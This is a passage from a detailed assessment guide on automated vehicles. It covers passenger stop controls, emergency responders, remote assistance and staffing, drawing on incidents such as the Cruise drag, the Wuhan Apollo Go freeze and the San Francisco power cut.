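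Bullying is a real possibility, but the evidence for it is thin, and a sample of 18 drivers can't show how common it would be. The case for a lamp seems good at Level 3 and above, where the police and other road users can't otherwise see that the car is driving itself. The case is poor at Level 2, because a human is still responsible and the lamp gives the impression that they aren't.

A manufacturer could do much to settle whether the lamps change how other road users behave by running a test on its own fleet. Where the law allows the lamps, the software can switch them on for a random half of trips, and the car's sensors can count how often others cut in, tailgate or step out in front of it. The car drives the same way with the lamps on or off, so any difference must come from the lamps or from chance.

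### Asking people who is driving

The assessor puts participants in a driving situation, or shows them one, and asks who is driving and who would have to answer for a mistake. The assessor also asks passengers who would respond if they called for help. The assessor writes down the correct answers before the first participant arrives, with a lawyer's help on the question of who would have to answer for a mistake.

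| Situation | Who is driving | Who would answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 in stand-by | The driver, without assistance | The driver |
| Level 2 active | The driver, with assistance | The driver |
| Level 3 active | The software | Not normally the user; national law decides |
| Driverless taxi | The software, even while staff are talking | The operator or manufacturer, under national law |
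| Remotely driven car | A distant human | The remote driver or the company, under national law |

A defect in the car can shift the blame in any of these rows, so the key should give the answer for the normal case and be labelled that way.

The test has to include a mix of situations, because if every car is driverless, someone who always answers "the software" gets full marks without being able to tell who or what is driving. Guessing also inflates the score. With two equally likely answers, 70% correct is the expected result if 40% of people know the answer and the other 60% guess. An "I don't know" option reduces guessing and separates people who are unsure, and may look again, from those who are confidently wrong.

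Results should distinguish between people who wrongly think the software is driving and people who wrongly think a human is, because the two mistakes have different consequences. A Level 2 driver who thinks the software is in charge may stop watching, while a Level 3 driver who thinks she is driving when the software is merely works harder than she needs to. For a pedestrian, the more dangerous mistake may be to think a driverless car has an attentive human driver who has seen him wave.

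To test whether the mistakes matter, it is better to randomly vary what people know than to compare people who answered correctly with people who didn't, since careful people probably do better at both the questions and the driving. In an invented example, 200 drivers use a Level 2 car in a simulator, half randomly assigned the current display and half a new one that announces every loss of automated steering. The steering then drops out on a gentle bend. Of the 100 drivers with the old display, 30 wrongly believe that the car is still steering, compared with 10 of the 100 with the new one, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval about 9 to 31). Fifteen drivers with the old display leave the lane, compared with 7 with the new one, a difference of 8 points (95% interval about −1 to 17).

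The new display clearly corrected a false belief about who was steering. It is still unclear whether it also kept cars in their lane, so the manufacturer should not claim that it did. Some drivers may have known that the steering had stopped but been slow to act, while others may have thought it was still working but had a hand on the wheel anyway. To find out whether the display kept cars in their lane, the assessor needs to test more drivers and should question half of them only after the bend, because asking drivers who is steering is likely to make them take the wheel.

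## Testing stop buttons and other ways to halt the car

Passengers may know that software is driving the car but have no way to stop it. CR1.10 is about aborting a trip safely, so a test has to record whether the button works, where the car stops and what it does next.

### Who can stop the car

At least seven mechanisms can halt an automated car. They differ in who acts and what follows.

| Mechanism | Who acts | What follows | Main weakness |
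|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Driver or fallback user | The car slows as hard as the person presses | The person may not be watching |
| Pull-over request | Passenger | The car drives on until it finds a safe place | This can take minutes |
| Emergency stop | Passenger | The car stops almost at once, in its lane if necessary | It may stand in live traffic |
| Emergency call | Passenger, then remote staff | Nothing, until staff act | It needs a network and a free agent |
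| Remote stop | Remote staff | The car pulls over or stops in its lane | It needs a network |
| Official instruction | Police officer or firefighter | The car stops, gives way or moves off | The car must recognise the person and the instruction |
| Fleet halt | Operator, or a shared fault | Many cars stop at about the same time | Some will be in dangerous places |

A Level 3 car also stops by itself after an ignored takeover request, which belongs to the handover tests.

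The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme linked to SAE International, distinguishes the emergency stop from the emergency call. According to WardsAuto's report of the definitions, an emergency stop brings the car to a controlled stop, while an emergency call connects the passenger to fleet staff, who can reroute the car or have it pull over. Labels in the cabin can make the two hard to tell apart. MOIA, which is testing automated shuttles in Germany with safety drivers on board, has a red "SOS/Stop" button that connects the rider to the fleet control centre. A rider who reads "Stop" will expect the vehicle to slow down. For now the safety driver can brake, but a vehicle without one would need a different label or a different button.

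Remote stops can also be slow. InsideEVs describes a Tesla robotaxi that kept circling a car park. The rider called support on the sixth loop, but the car drove another lap before a second agent stopped it. About a minute later, it slowly drove off again.

### Why an instant stop can be the wrong response

Under EU rules, a car bringing itself to a minimal risk condition should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless it has a severe failure. At a constant deceleration *a*, a car travelling at speed *v* needs *v/a* seconds and *v²/(2a)* metres to stop.

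| Speed | Time to stop at 4 m/s² | Distance | Added by half a second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.1 s | 9 m | 4 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 24 m | 7 m |
| 100 km/h | 6.9 s | 96 m | 14 m |
| 130 km/h | 9.0 s | 163 m | 18 m |

Harder braking would shorten these distances but endanger the people behind. A driver who follows one second behind a robotaxi at 100 km/h might need 1.5 seconds to react. If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², the driver can just avoid hitting it by braking at 4.7 m/s². If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver would need about 11 m/s², which ordinary tyres can't deliver. A button that triggered full braking would stop the robotaxi three and a half seconds sooner than braking at 4 m/s², but it might cause a rear-end crash.

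A car that has stopped in a traffic lane can still be hit, and the risk grows the longer it stays there. Suppose 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and one driver in 10,000 fails to notice a stationary car. The chance of a crash is then about 0.3% after two minutes and 18% after two hours. These rates are invented, but a two-hour stop is realistic. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis of Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the streets of Wuhan, and police thought a system fault was the cause. *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that one rider spent nearly two hours in a car that had stopped on an expressway. He needed half an hour and more than a dozen calls to reach customer service, which told him to stay inside. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place.

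The police said that passengers could get out safely and that nobody was hurt. This is hard to reconcile with one rider's account in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. He said his car stood in the middle of a ring road with lorries speeding past on both sides, and he called its SOS system useless. His video showed his calls to the number on the rear screen being cut off repeatedly. The trade outlet Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that as many as 100 cars may have stopped and that some were hit from behind. It also reports that the cars did not pull over to the roadside and that the app kept showing trips as normal. Experts it consulted suspected a communications failure, which, if they are right, both stopped the cars and cut passengers off from help.

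Pulling over can also be the wrong response. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash.

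The Cruise car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Moving to the kerb is usually safer than standing in a lane, but after hitting a person a car should stay where it is until someone has looked underneath. A collision test should therefore leave a dummy under the car and keep running and recording well after the car first stops. California's DMV said that the video Cruise first showed the agency ended at the initial stop, though Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video.

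Tesla's advice to riders could recreate the problem of a car driving on with a person underneath it. *Get Support With Robotaxi* describes a car that stops in its lane when it detects a collision, which is the right default. If the car is still moving, Tesla tells riders to tap "Pull Over". But a car that hasn't detected the collision may also not have detected a person underneath it, and a pull-over request lets it keep driving while it looks for a place to stop. The rider needs a control that stops the car in its lane.

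### What four companies offer passengers

The table uses the companies' own instructions for Waymo, Zoox and Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without pedals or a steering wheel. The entry for Apollo Go comes from *Comparing Robotaxis*, in which the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes rides he took in early 2025.

| Service | To end a trip early | In an emergency | Does a person confirm first? |
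|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" on the screen or in the app | Call to Support, or to 911 through the app | No, though Support may call |
| Zoox | "Pull Over" on the screen, or a call to Support | Overhead button that calls Support | Yes |
| Tesla Cybercab | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app | Overhead STOP button; door lever | No, though Support may call |
| Apollo Go | Apparently only by changing the destination in the app | SOS option on the screen | Unknown |

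The Cybercab's controls are the most confusing. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) reserves the STOP button between the ceiling lights for emergencies, but the button sends the same kind of pull-over request as the touchscreen. A frightened rider who wants the car to stop immediately will press STOP, but the car will keep driving until it pulls over. To stop the car in its lane, the rider has to pull the door lever firmly all the way up, which also releases the door. A light pull does nothing during a trip, and at highway speed even a full pull may only start a pull-over. The guide also contradicts itself about when to use the full pull, which one caution reserves for a loss of power and the emergency page recommends for imminent danger.

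This is still more than Tesla's first riders had. They could ask the car to pull over, but according to Not a Tesla App, only the employee in the front passenger seat had a "Stop in Lane" control.

According to Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025), riders must go through a support agent to stop the car. When a rider taps "Pull Over", Support contacts the cabin to confirm the request, and the car then stops at the earliest safe opportunity. The overhead emergency button only places a call, which may take a moment to connect. Having a person confirm the request filters out mistakes, but it makes the stop depend on a working network and an available agent. If riders can't reach Support, they are to use the emergency door handle, which lets them out of a stationary car but doesn't stop a moving one.

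When a rider asks to pull over, the car starts looking for a safe spot without waiting for an agent, and the rider can cancel the request, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. In Smith's experience, the car could take several minutes and several city blocks to stop. Since August 2026, riders in Waymo's new Ojai cars can also ask Google's Gemini assistant to pull over, according to Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026). A voice command helps people who can't see or reach the screen, but it needs separate tests with several people talking, a crying rider, and a child telling her brother to "stop it".

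Smith found no way to make an Apollo Go car stop early, though he didn't try asking an agent. A stop control would not have helped the Wuhan riders, because their cars had already stopped. They lacked a way to get the cars moved.

### Choosing where to go

Passengers' choice of destination and route belongs under CR1.4, which covers other unintended interference with people's decisions. All four services let riders change the destination during a trip, though Waymo has some limits. Smith found Apollo Go much less flexible about where a trip could end. Its cars used fixed stopping points, some nearly two kilometres from places inside the service area, and if another vehicle was blocking the point, the car waited instead of stopping just behind it.

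Riders have less control over the route. Waymo's cars were not using freeways when Smith rode in San Francisco, which at least doubled the length of one trip. Avoiding freeways may have been a sensible precaution, but passengers should know about it before booking.

Companies can also overrule the passenger. Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short* reports that in May 2026 Waymo ended a ride short of its destination because it had learned of a planned protest, and its support staff suggested taking an Uber or Lyft. A company that can decide which trips end near a protest has a power that no single driver had, although a taxi driver might also have refused to go on, and the car may have kept the rider out of trouble. An assessor should ask for a log of every trip the company shortened or diverted, including why, who approved it and what the rider was told. They can then take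 test trips, change the destination halfway, ask to avoid a particular road, and note whose decision prevailed.

### Police officers, firefighters and blocked roads

Emergency crews often need a car to move rather than stop. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had counted 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way. Robotaxis have also blocked first responders in Texas, which now requires operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reports that in July 2026 Zoox recalled the software of all 105 of its cars on public roads because one had struggled in heavy smoke.

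UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation*, draft guidance for the UN rules of June 2026, lists orders that "road safety agents" may give, such as to pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a certain road or not overtake. Agents may give these orders through lights, sirens, loudspeakers or written signs. The car does not have to interpret all of them itself, as the manufacturer may rely on remote staff or let the officer drive.

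Letting the officer drive worked in Wuhan because the cars still had steering wheels, but a car without one needs a substitute. Zoox's remote staff can play recorded messages outside the car, and Zoox (2025) tells rescuers to break a pane beside the doors to reach the emergency release. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* reports that first responders have to phone Tesla and show a badge before they can steer the car with the joystick. A fire crew blocked by a Cybercab would therefore have to call Tesla before they could steer it out of the way.

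A test should use firefighters who have never seen the vehicle and time them from their arrival until the lane is clear, once with a phone connection and once without. It should also include impostors, because a car that halts for anyone in a reflective vest would also halt for a robber wearing one. Having a remote agent check a badge first would help prevent this, but it would also delay ambulances.

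### What the rules require

EU Regulation 2022/1426 gives passengers of fully automated vehicles a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. The European Commission requires this manoeuvre to end in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, so the car need not stop immediately. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock when it is safe, and passengers must have a way out of a stationary vehicle. If the safety concept includes remote staff, passengers must be able to call them from the cabin, and the staff must be able to open powered doors.

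During the drafting, public transport operators asked whether a passenger's request to stop meant stopping right away, at the next station or at the safest place. Their question appears in the margin of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021). The final wording favours the safest place but sets no time limit. It also leaves open whether a company may require an agent's confirmation first, as Zoox does in the United States. The interpretation document by the European Commission Joint Research Centre has no guidance on these paragraphs, so each approval authority must decide for itself.

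The clause on crashes has a more serious gap. After an accident, the car must aim to stop and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it may not resume normal operation until its self-checks or an operator confirm that it is safe. Read literally, the clause permits what the Cruise car did, because pulling over is a minimal risk manoeuvre and arguably not normal operation. An assessor should ask for evidence that the car stays still after any contact with a person, even if the clause allows it to move.

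The United States has no comparable right to a passenger stop, and its recent decisions concern the driver's controls. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA exempted Zoox from eight vehicle safety standards, including the one on brakes. This was the agency's first such exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual driving controls, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. The exemption lasts until 31 July 2028 (both dates from NHTSA, 2026) and lets Zoox charge for rides, subject to state and local approval. NHTSA will use "Operational Authorizations", which it can update, to control where and how the cars run.

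Reports differ on how many cars this allows. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives 2,500 over two years, but *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026) gives 2,500 a year, which fits the 5,000 in other coverage. In June, NHTSA separately proposed a general rule that would allow robotaxis without brake pedals. The rule was still pending when Zoox got its exemption.

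Removing the pedals most affects rescuers and roadside staff, who could otherwise get in and drive the car away. It affects passengers less. Waymo's cars have pedals, for example, but riders are not allowed to touch them.

### Running the test

The first trial tests whether new passengers can find the stop control. Testers recruit people who have never used the service, give them only what a customer gets, and send them round a closed track. Midway, testers ask half of them to imagine feeling slightly sick and wanting to get out, and the other half to imagine the cabin filling with smoke. The testers record what each person touches first and how long it takes to find the control. If the car has a stop button, a passenger who phones Support instead has not found it, even if the call ends well. As with the voice assistants, 60 people in a row must succeed to show that the failure rate is below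 5%, and here each must do so within ten seconds.

Disabled riders need separate trials. The UK Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services (APS) to perform* (2025) offers a model for recruiting them. The study put 91 people through simulated robotaxi emergencies in virtual reality, including people with physical, hearing and vision impairments, neurodivergent people and ten children. Each participant experienced three of six scenarios, such as a collision, a wrong stopping point, or a fire with doors that would not open. The scenes lasted 10 to 15 seconds, and a moderator then asked participants what they would do. This method is good for discovering needs but can't show how many people would get out in time. Measuring that requires a real cabin and enough participants, because even if ten wheelchair users all got out, the true failure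 rate could still be 26%.

Testing in a real cabin can also reveal faults that testers might not think to ask about. Evinced's *Zoox, accessibility, and the curb* describes what happened when Lucy Greco, a blind accessibility expert, tried a Zoox in Las Vegas. The only Braille in the cabin was on the emergency call button, and she set off a call by touching it lightly to read it. Staff asked her not to press it again except in an emergency.

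The testers then repeat every trial with the car's antennas disconnected, so that it has no network, and again with the support line busy. Each control the passenger presses should still make the car begin to stop. A control that only places a call fails this trial, and the file should list it as a way to call support, not as a stop control.

Timing starts when the passenger decides to stop, because braking is usually the shortest part of the process. If a rider at 50 km/h takes 5 seconds to find the control, an agent takes 15 to answer and confirm, and the car looks for a space for 20, the car travels 556 metres before it begins to brake and 580 in total. Removing the agent's step would save 208 metres, while doubling the braking force would save 12. Testers should report each stage separately, along with the slowest results, and check that the car tells the rider at once that it has accepted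 the request. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) suggests acknowledging the request with a spoken message or an immediate slight deceleration, which a deaf rider would feel.

To judge where the car stops, testers press the button just before a tunnel, a level crossing, a junction, a fire station exit and a motorway stretch without a hard shoulder. Before each test, they write down the best stopping place the car could reach. The car's search for a place to stop can itself be dangerous. In April 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas missed its exit and tried to pull over on a highway while, by the rider's account, traffic passed at 80 to 90 mph. The connection to a support agent dropped seconds after the agent came on the line, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*.

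Once the car has stopped, people try to get out with the power on, with the power off and with one door blocked. The Cybercab's mechanical release may shatter a closed window if the car has no power, and its doors may be heavy, so this trial should include someone with weak arms. Testers should also check whether the car warns of approaching traffic in a way a blind rider can use.

To test for misuse, testers lean on the button, hit it with a rucksack, let a child play with it and press it ten times in a row. They should also try the car with two passengers who disagree about whether to stop. If anyone in the cabin can cancel a pull-over, an attacker can cancel the victim's request. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium left open whether passengers should be able to abort an emergency stop. If someone requested a stop out of fear, it seems safer to let only a staff member who has spoken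 to that person cancel it.

### Whether passengers should have an emergency stop

Companies may leave out a stop button because a passenger in the back can't judge the traffic behind, while the software usually can. False presses will also outnumber real emergencies. In a hypothetical fleet with 100,000 rides a week, a false press in one ride in 10,000 and a real need to stop in one in a million would mean ten false stops a week and one real one every ten weeks. The button is then worth having only if it prevents more than 100 times as much harm in a real emergency as a false press causes. It easily meets that condition if the car stops at the kerb, where a false press causes a delay of a few minutes, but it may not if the car stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

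In some emergencies, stopping is the worst choice. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* describes riders harassed by people outside the car. These riders needed the car to drive away, which a person on the line can help with but a stop button can't.

In 2019, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommended an emergency stop that is always available to passengers. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020) acknowledges that there is no consensus and recommends an emergency stop, an emergency call, or both. The AVSC's director, Edward Straub, compared the features to the stop and call buttons in a lift, according to ANSI (2020). The comparison is weak because a stopped car, unlike a stopped lift, can be hit from behind. American codes have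 also long put the stop switch in most passenger lifts behind a key or a locked cover, leaving the public with only the call button.

But a call button alone works only if the network is up, an agent is free and the agent believes the caller. In Wuhan, the first two conditions failed for many people at once. It also depends on the car's software not being the problem, but a passenger may know better than the software, for example when the car has not detected a person underneath it. Two-step controls and threats to ban people who misuse the button reduce false presses, but they deter riders who are unsure whether their emergency counts, and controls that require a two-handed movement exclude some disabled people.

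European rail rules offer a better arrangement. When a passenger pulls the alarm on a moving train, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge it and can then choose a suitable place to stop. If the driver doesn't respond, the train brakes. A robotaxi could work the same way. Staff could delay a stop until the car is out of a tunnel, and the car would pull over by itself if nobody answered. Below perhaps 30 km/h, the car could stop in its lane at once, because it needs only 9 metres to stop. The objections to an emergency stop are good reasons not to give passengers a button for full braking at motorway speed, but they don't justify making passengers get someone else's permission to stop the car.

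## Judging remote supervision of driverless cars

Several of the stop controls in robotaxis only start a call to remote staff. Since nobody in a driverless car can drive it, human control during a trip rests with these staff and with the company. The staff are on the loop at best, while the company is in command because it decides whether the fleet runs. An assessor has to find out what each of them can do, and how much of that they can still do when things go wrong.

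### One call, from question to next move

On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

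Senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven American companies in February 2026, and Waymo's reply described the usual course of such a call. The companies' replies are in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. According to Waymo's letter, the car's request goes to an available agent who is certified for that kind of question. The agent looks at the scene, answers, and returns to a pool, and may help a different car next. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds". Meanwhile, the software keeps driving and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. If advice arrives, the software compares it with what the sensors show at that moment and may reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

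All seven companies say that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The cyclist example supports this for one kind of mistake, a path that leads into something the sensors can detect. The Austin car requested help because its software could not interpret the signals with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. An assessor should test wrong paths and false information separately, because a car may be very good at rejecting wrong paths and still have no way to recognize false information.

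### Why remote driving is different

In remote driving, the picture takes time to reach the distant driver, and the driver's command takes time to travel back. If each takes a quarter of a second, the car covers 6.7 metres at 30 mph, 2.2 metres at 10 mph and less than half a metre at 2 mph, not counting the driver's reaction time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that compares the seven companies' answers, cites research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report adds that nobody has identified a comparable limit for remote assistance.

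A lost connection is worse than a slow one. Software still drives a car that only receives remote assistance, but a remotely driven car has no driver once the connection is lost and must stop by itself.

Tesla is the only one of the seven that reports letting staff drive its cars remotely. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a last resort. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car enforces a limit of 10 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports three crashes after such takeovers. One operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, and another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. In May 2026,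 an operator in Houston was getting a car out of a dead-end road when it hit a tree stump at 2 mph.

Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in these reports ended in a collision, but crash reports cover only collisions, and Tesla doesn't publish the number of interventions that went well. The Houston crash happened at 2 mph, so a faster link would hardly have helped. The more likely problem is what the operator could see, since Tesla described the stump as hidden.

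The Tesla crash also shows why job titles are unreliable. Tesla refers to a "remote assistance operator" in its description of the crash, but lists a remote driver on the form it filed. It is better to classify a remote job by whether the software could have rejected the movement. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with fixed steering angles. In February 2026 the company said nobody had used it outside training.

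### What the companies disclose

The table combines the letters with later answers that Markey's office obtained.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Working pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 7¾ hours, with 10 minutes' break for every 75 worked |
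| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Typically 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Shifts such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. |
| Zoox | United States, several centres | 333 ms at worst | Not given |

Only Waymo gave a headcount. It had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars if the whole fleet is on the road. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo nevertheless treats its staff-to-car ratio as confidential, and its representatives declined to give it at a city hearing in March 2026.

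All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help, but published figures for Waymo give an upper limit on the time agents spend helping. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week, and the company reported 400,000 paid trips a week, so agents can't spend more than about 1.8 minutes on the average trip. People therefore can't be secretly driving the cars most of the time. The figures don't show whether help is available when many cars need it at once.

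Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not informative because the software settles most of them itself. This argument has some merit, but Waymo also withholds the useful figures, which are how many requests a human answered and how many answers changed what the car did. Motional reports that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but this share could fall while the total number of interactions rose.

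Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request, retrains them every six months and withdraws certification at once after a mistake. Motional's training programme takes about 60 days. May Mobility's trainees start in simulation, then move to closed roads and finally to supervised work on public roads. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed an industry best practice. None of the seven companies disclosed how often its agents give the wrong answers that training is meant to prevent. Waymo measures agents on both handling time and correctness, and an assessor should ask which takes priority when they conflict.

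Markey's office is most critical of Waymo's overseas staff. Its argument about delay is weak, since an extra 100 milliseconds hardly matters in an exchange that lasts seconds. It has a better argument about licences. Agents in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence and may not know American road rules as well, although Waymo trains them on those rules. However, the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan.

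### Who carries the duty in law

Countries disagree about whether the responsible party should be a person or a company.

| Place | Who carries the duty | What the law asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | An individual, the technical supervisor | Assess and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes, deactivate the system if necessary, contact passengers after a safety stop |
| Britain | A licensed company, the operator of cars with no user in charge | Detect problems during journeys and respond to them |
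| Japan | A supervisor whom the permit holder appoints | Oversee the service from on board or through remote equipment |
| California | The company with the permit | Train remote operators, keep a two-way link with the car, answer emergency services |
| Texas | The authorised company | Give first responders a plan that includes how to reach support staff |

Germany's Road Traffic Act has had the most detailed scheme for remote supervision since 2021. The supervisor doesn't have to watch each car continuously. The car must reject any manoeuvre that would endanger people, and it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the radio link breaks. Both duties are easy to test. A separate German ordinance has covered remote driving since December 2025, so a company can't use its permission for one activity to carry out the other.

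Japan's law, in force since April 2023, requires the supervisor to end the automated service if the remote monitoring equipment isn't working. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which the government plans to implement fully in the second half of 2027, puts the general duty on the operator. Giving the duty to a company is better where the likely failure is too few staff, because no individual supervisor can fix that, but giving it to an individual makes it clearer who decided on a particular manoeuvre. The German, British and Japanese statutes don't specify how many cars one person may supervise.

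Under California's newest rules, in force since July 2026, emergency officials can tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, and it must answer officials' calls within 30 seconds. Texas relies mainly on the car's own ability to reach a minimal risk condition and doesn't create a supervisor role like Germany's. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, and the UN rules of June 2026 won't fill that gap soon because their drafters left remote assistance for later work.

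### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

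Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission more detail. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. The cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is a count of stops, and one car could stop several times.

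The city's experience was worse than you would expect from the 96% figure. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 and were still asking for an arrival time at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. It says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and it thinks its records miss many cases because staff were busy with the emergency.

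Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Before Waymo had explained itself, Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered three possible causes: the cars had lost their connection, they had rejected staff's suggestions, or the company had handled the queue of requests badly. Waymo's later account best fits the third. Smith also noticed cars blocking other cars, so answering requests in order of arrival may not free any cars, because the first in the queue may be stuck behind a later one.

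Smith also questions whether such a car is Level 4. If it waits for advice in a live lane where a human driver would have moved on, he suggests it is arguably Level 3. The argument has force, since a Level 4 car should need no human fallback. Waymo can reply that being cautious at a dark traffic signal is not a failure, but that caution was tolerable only while remote staff answered the car's requests quickly.

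Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights that are out, a company director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same jam, but it removes a human check. Waymo has records that would show how much that check added. If agents almost always answered "go", it added little and the change is sensible, but if they sometimes answered "wait", an assessor should ask what now keeps cars from going in those cases.

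### Why average staffing is misleading

A control room can fail quickly. Suppose 2,000 cars each send one request every two hours, and each request takes an agent one minute. That makes 1,000 requests, or 1,000 minutes of work, every hour, which keeps about 17 agents busy on average.

Seventeen agents would still be too few, because requests arrive irregularly. The standard queueing formula, Erlang C, gives the average wait if requests arrive at random and their lengths vary around an average of one minute.

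| Agents on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 91% | 2.7 minutes |
| 20 | 34% | 6 seconds |
| 25 | 4% | 0.3 seconds |

A company with 25 agents for 2,000 cars would seem well staffed on ordinary days. But if a power failure made each car need an answer every five minutes, the company would get 24,000 requests an hour and need 400 agents to answer them. The 25 on duty could answer only 25 requests a minute. If the cars stood still until they got an answer, most of the fleet would be standing after ten minutes. Each car would soon wait about 75 minutes for every four minutes of driving, with around 1,875 cars waiting at any moment.

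The disruption in San Francisco was much milder than in this example, because the software resolved many questions itself and not every car met dark traffic signals. The example leaves out both factors to show what the safety case has to cover. It is fair to assume that requests for help arrive at random when they are caused by blocked driveways or badly parked vans, but a power cut, a flood or a faulty update can make every car need help at once. No company will keep 400 people on duty in case this happens. It has to make the cars need less help, get them out of traffic while they wait, or run fewer of them. In the example, 25 agents can support at most 125 cars during the power cut, so the company would have to take more than nine-tenths of its fleet off the road within minutes.

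### Deciding whether the service should run

Taking cars off the road is a human-in-command decision, but it takes time to carry out. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended rides about an hour after the surge began, yet the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. The cars were still in the streets and had to park or return to the depot. An assessor should therefore measure the time from the suspension until the last car is out of the way.

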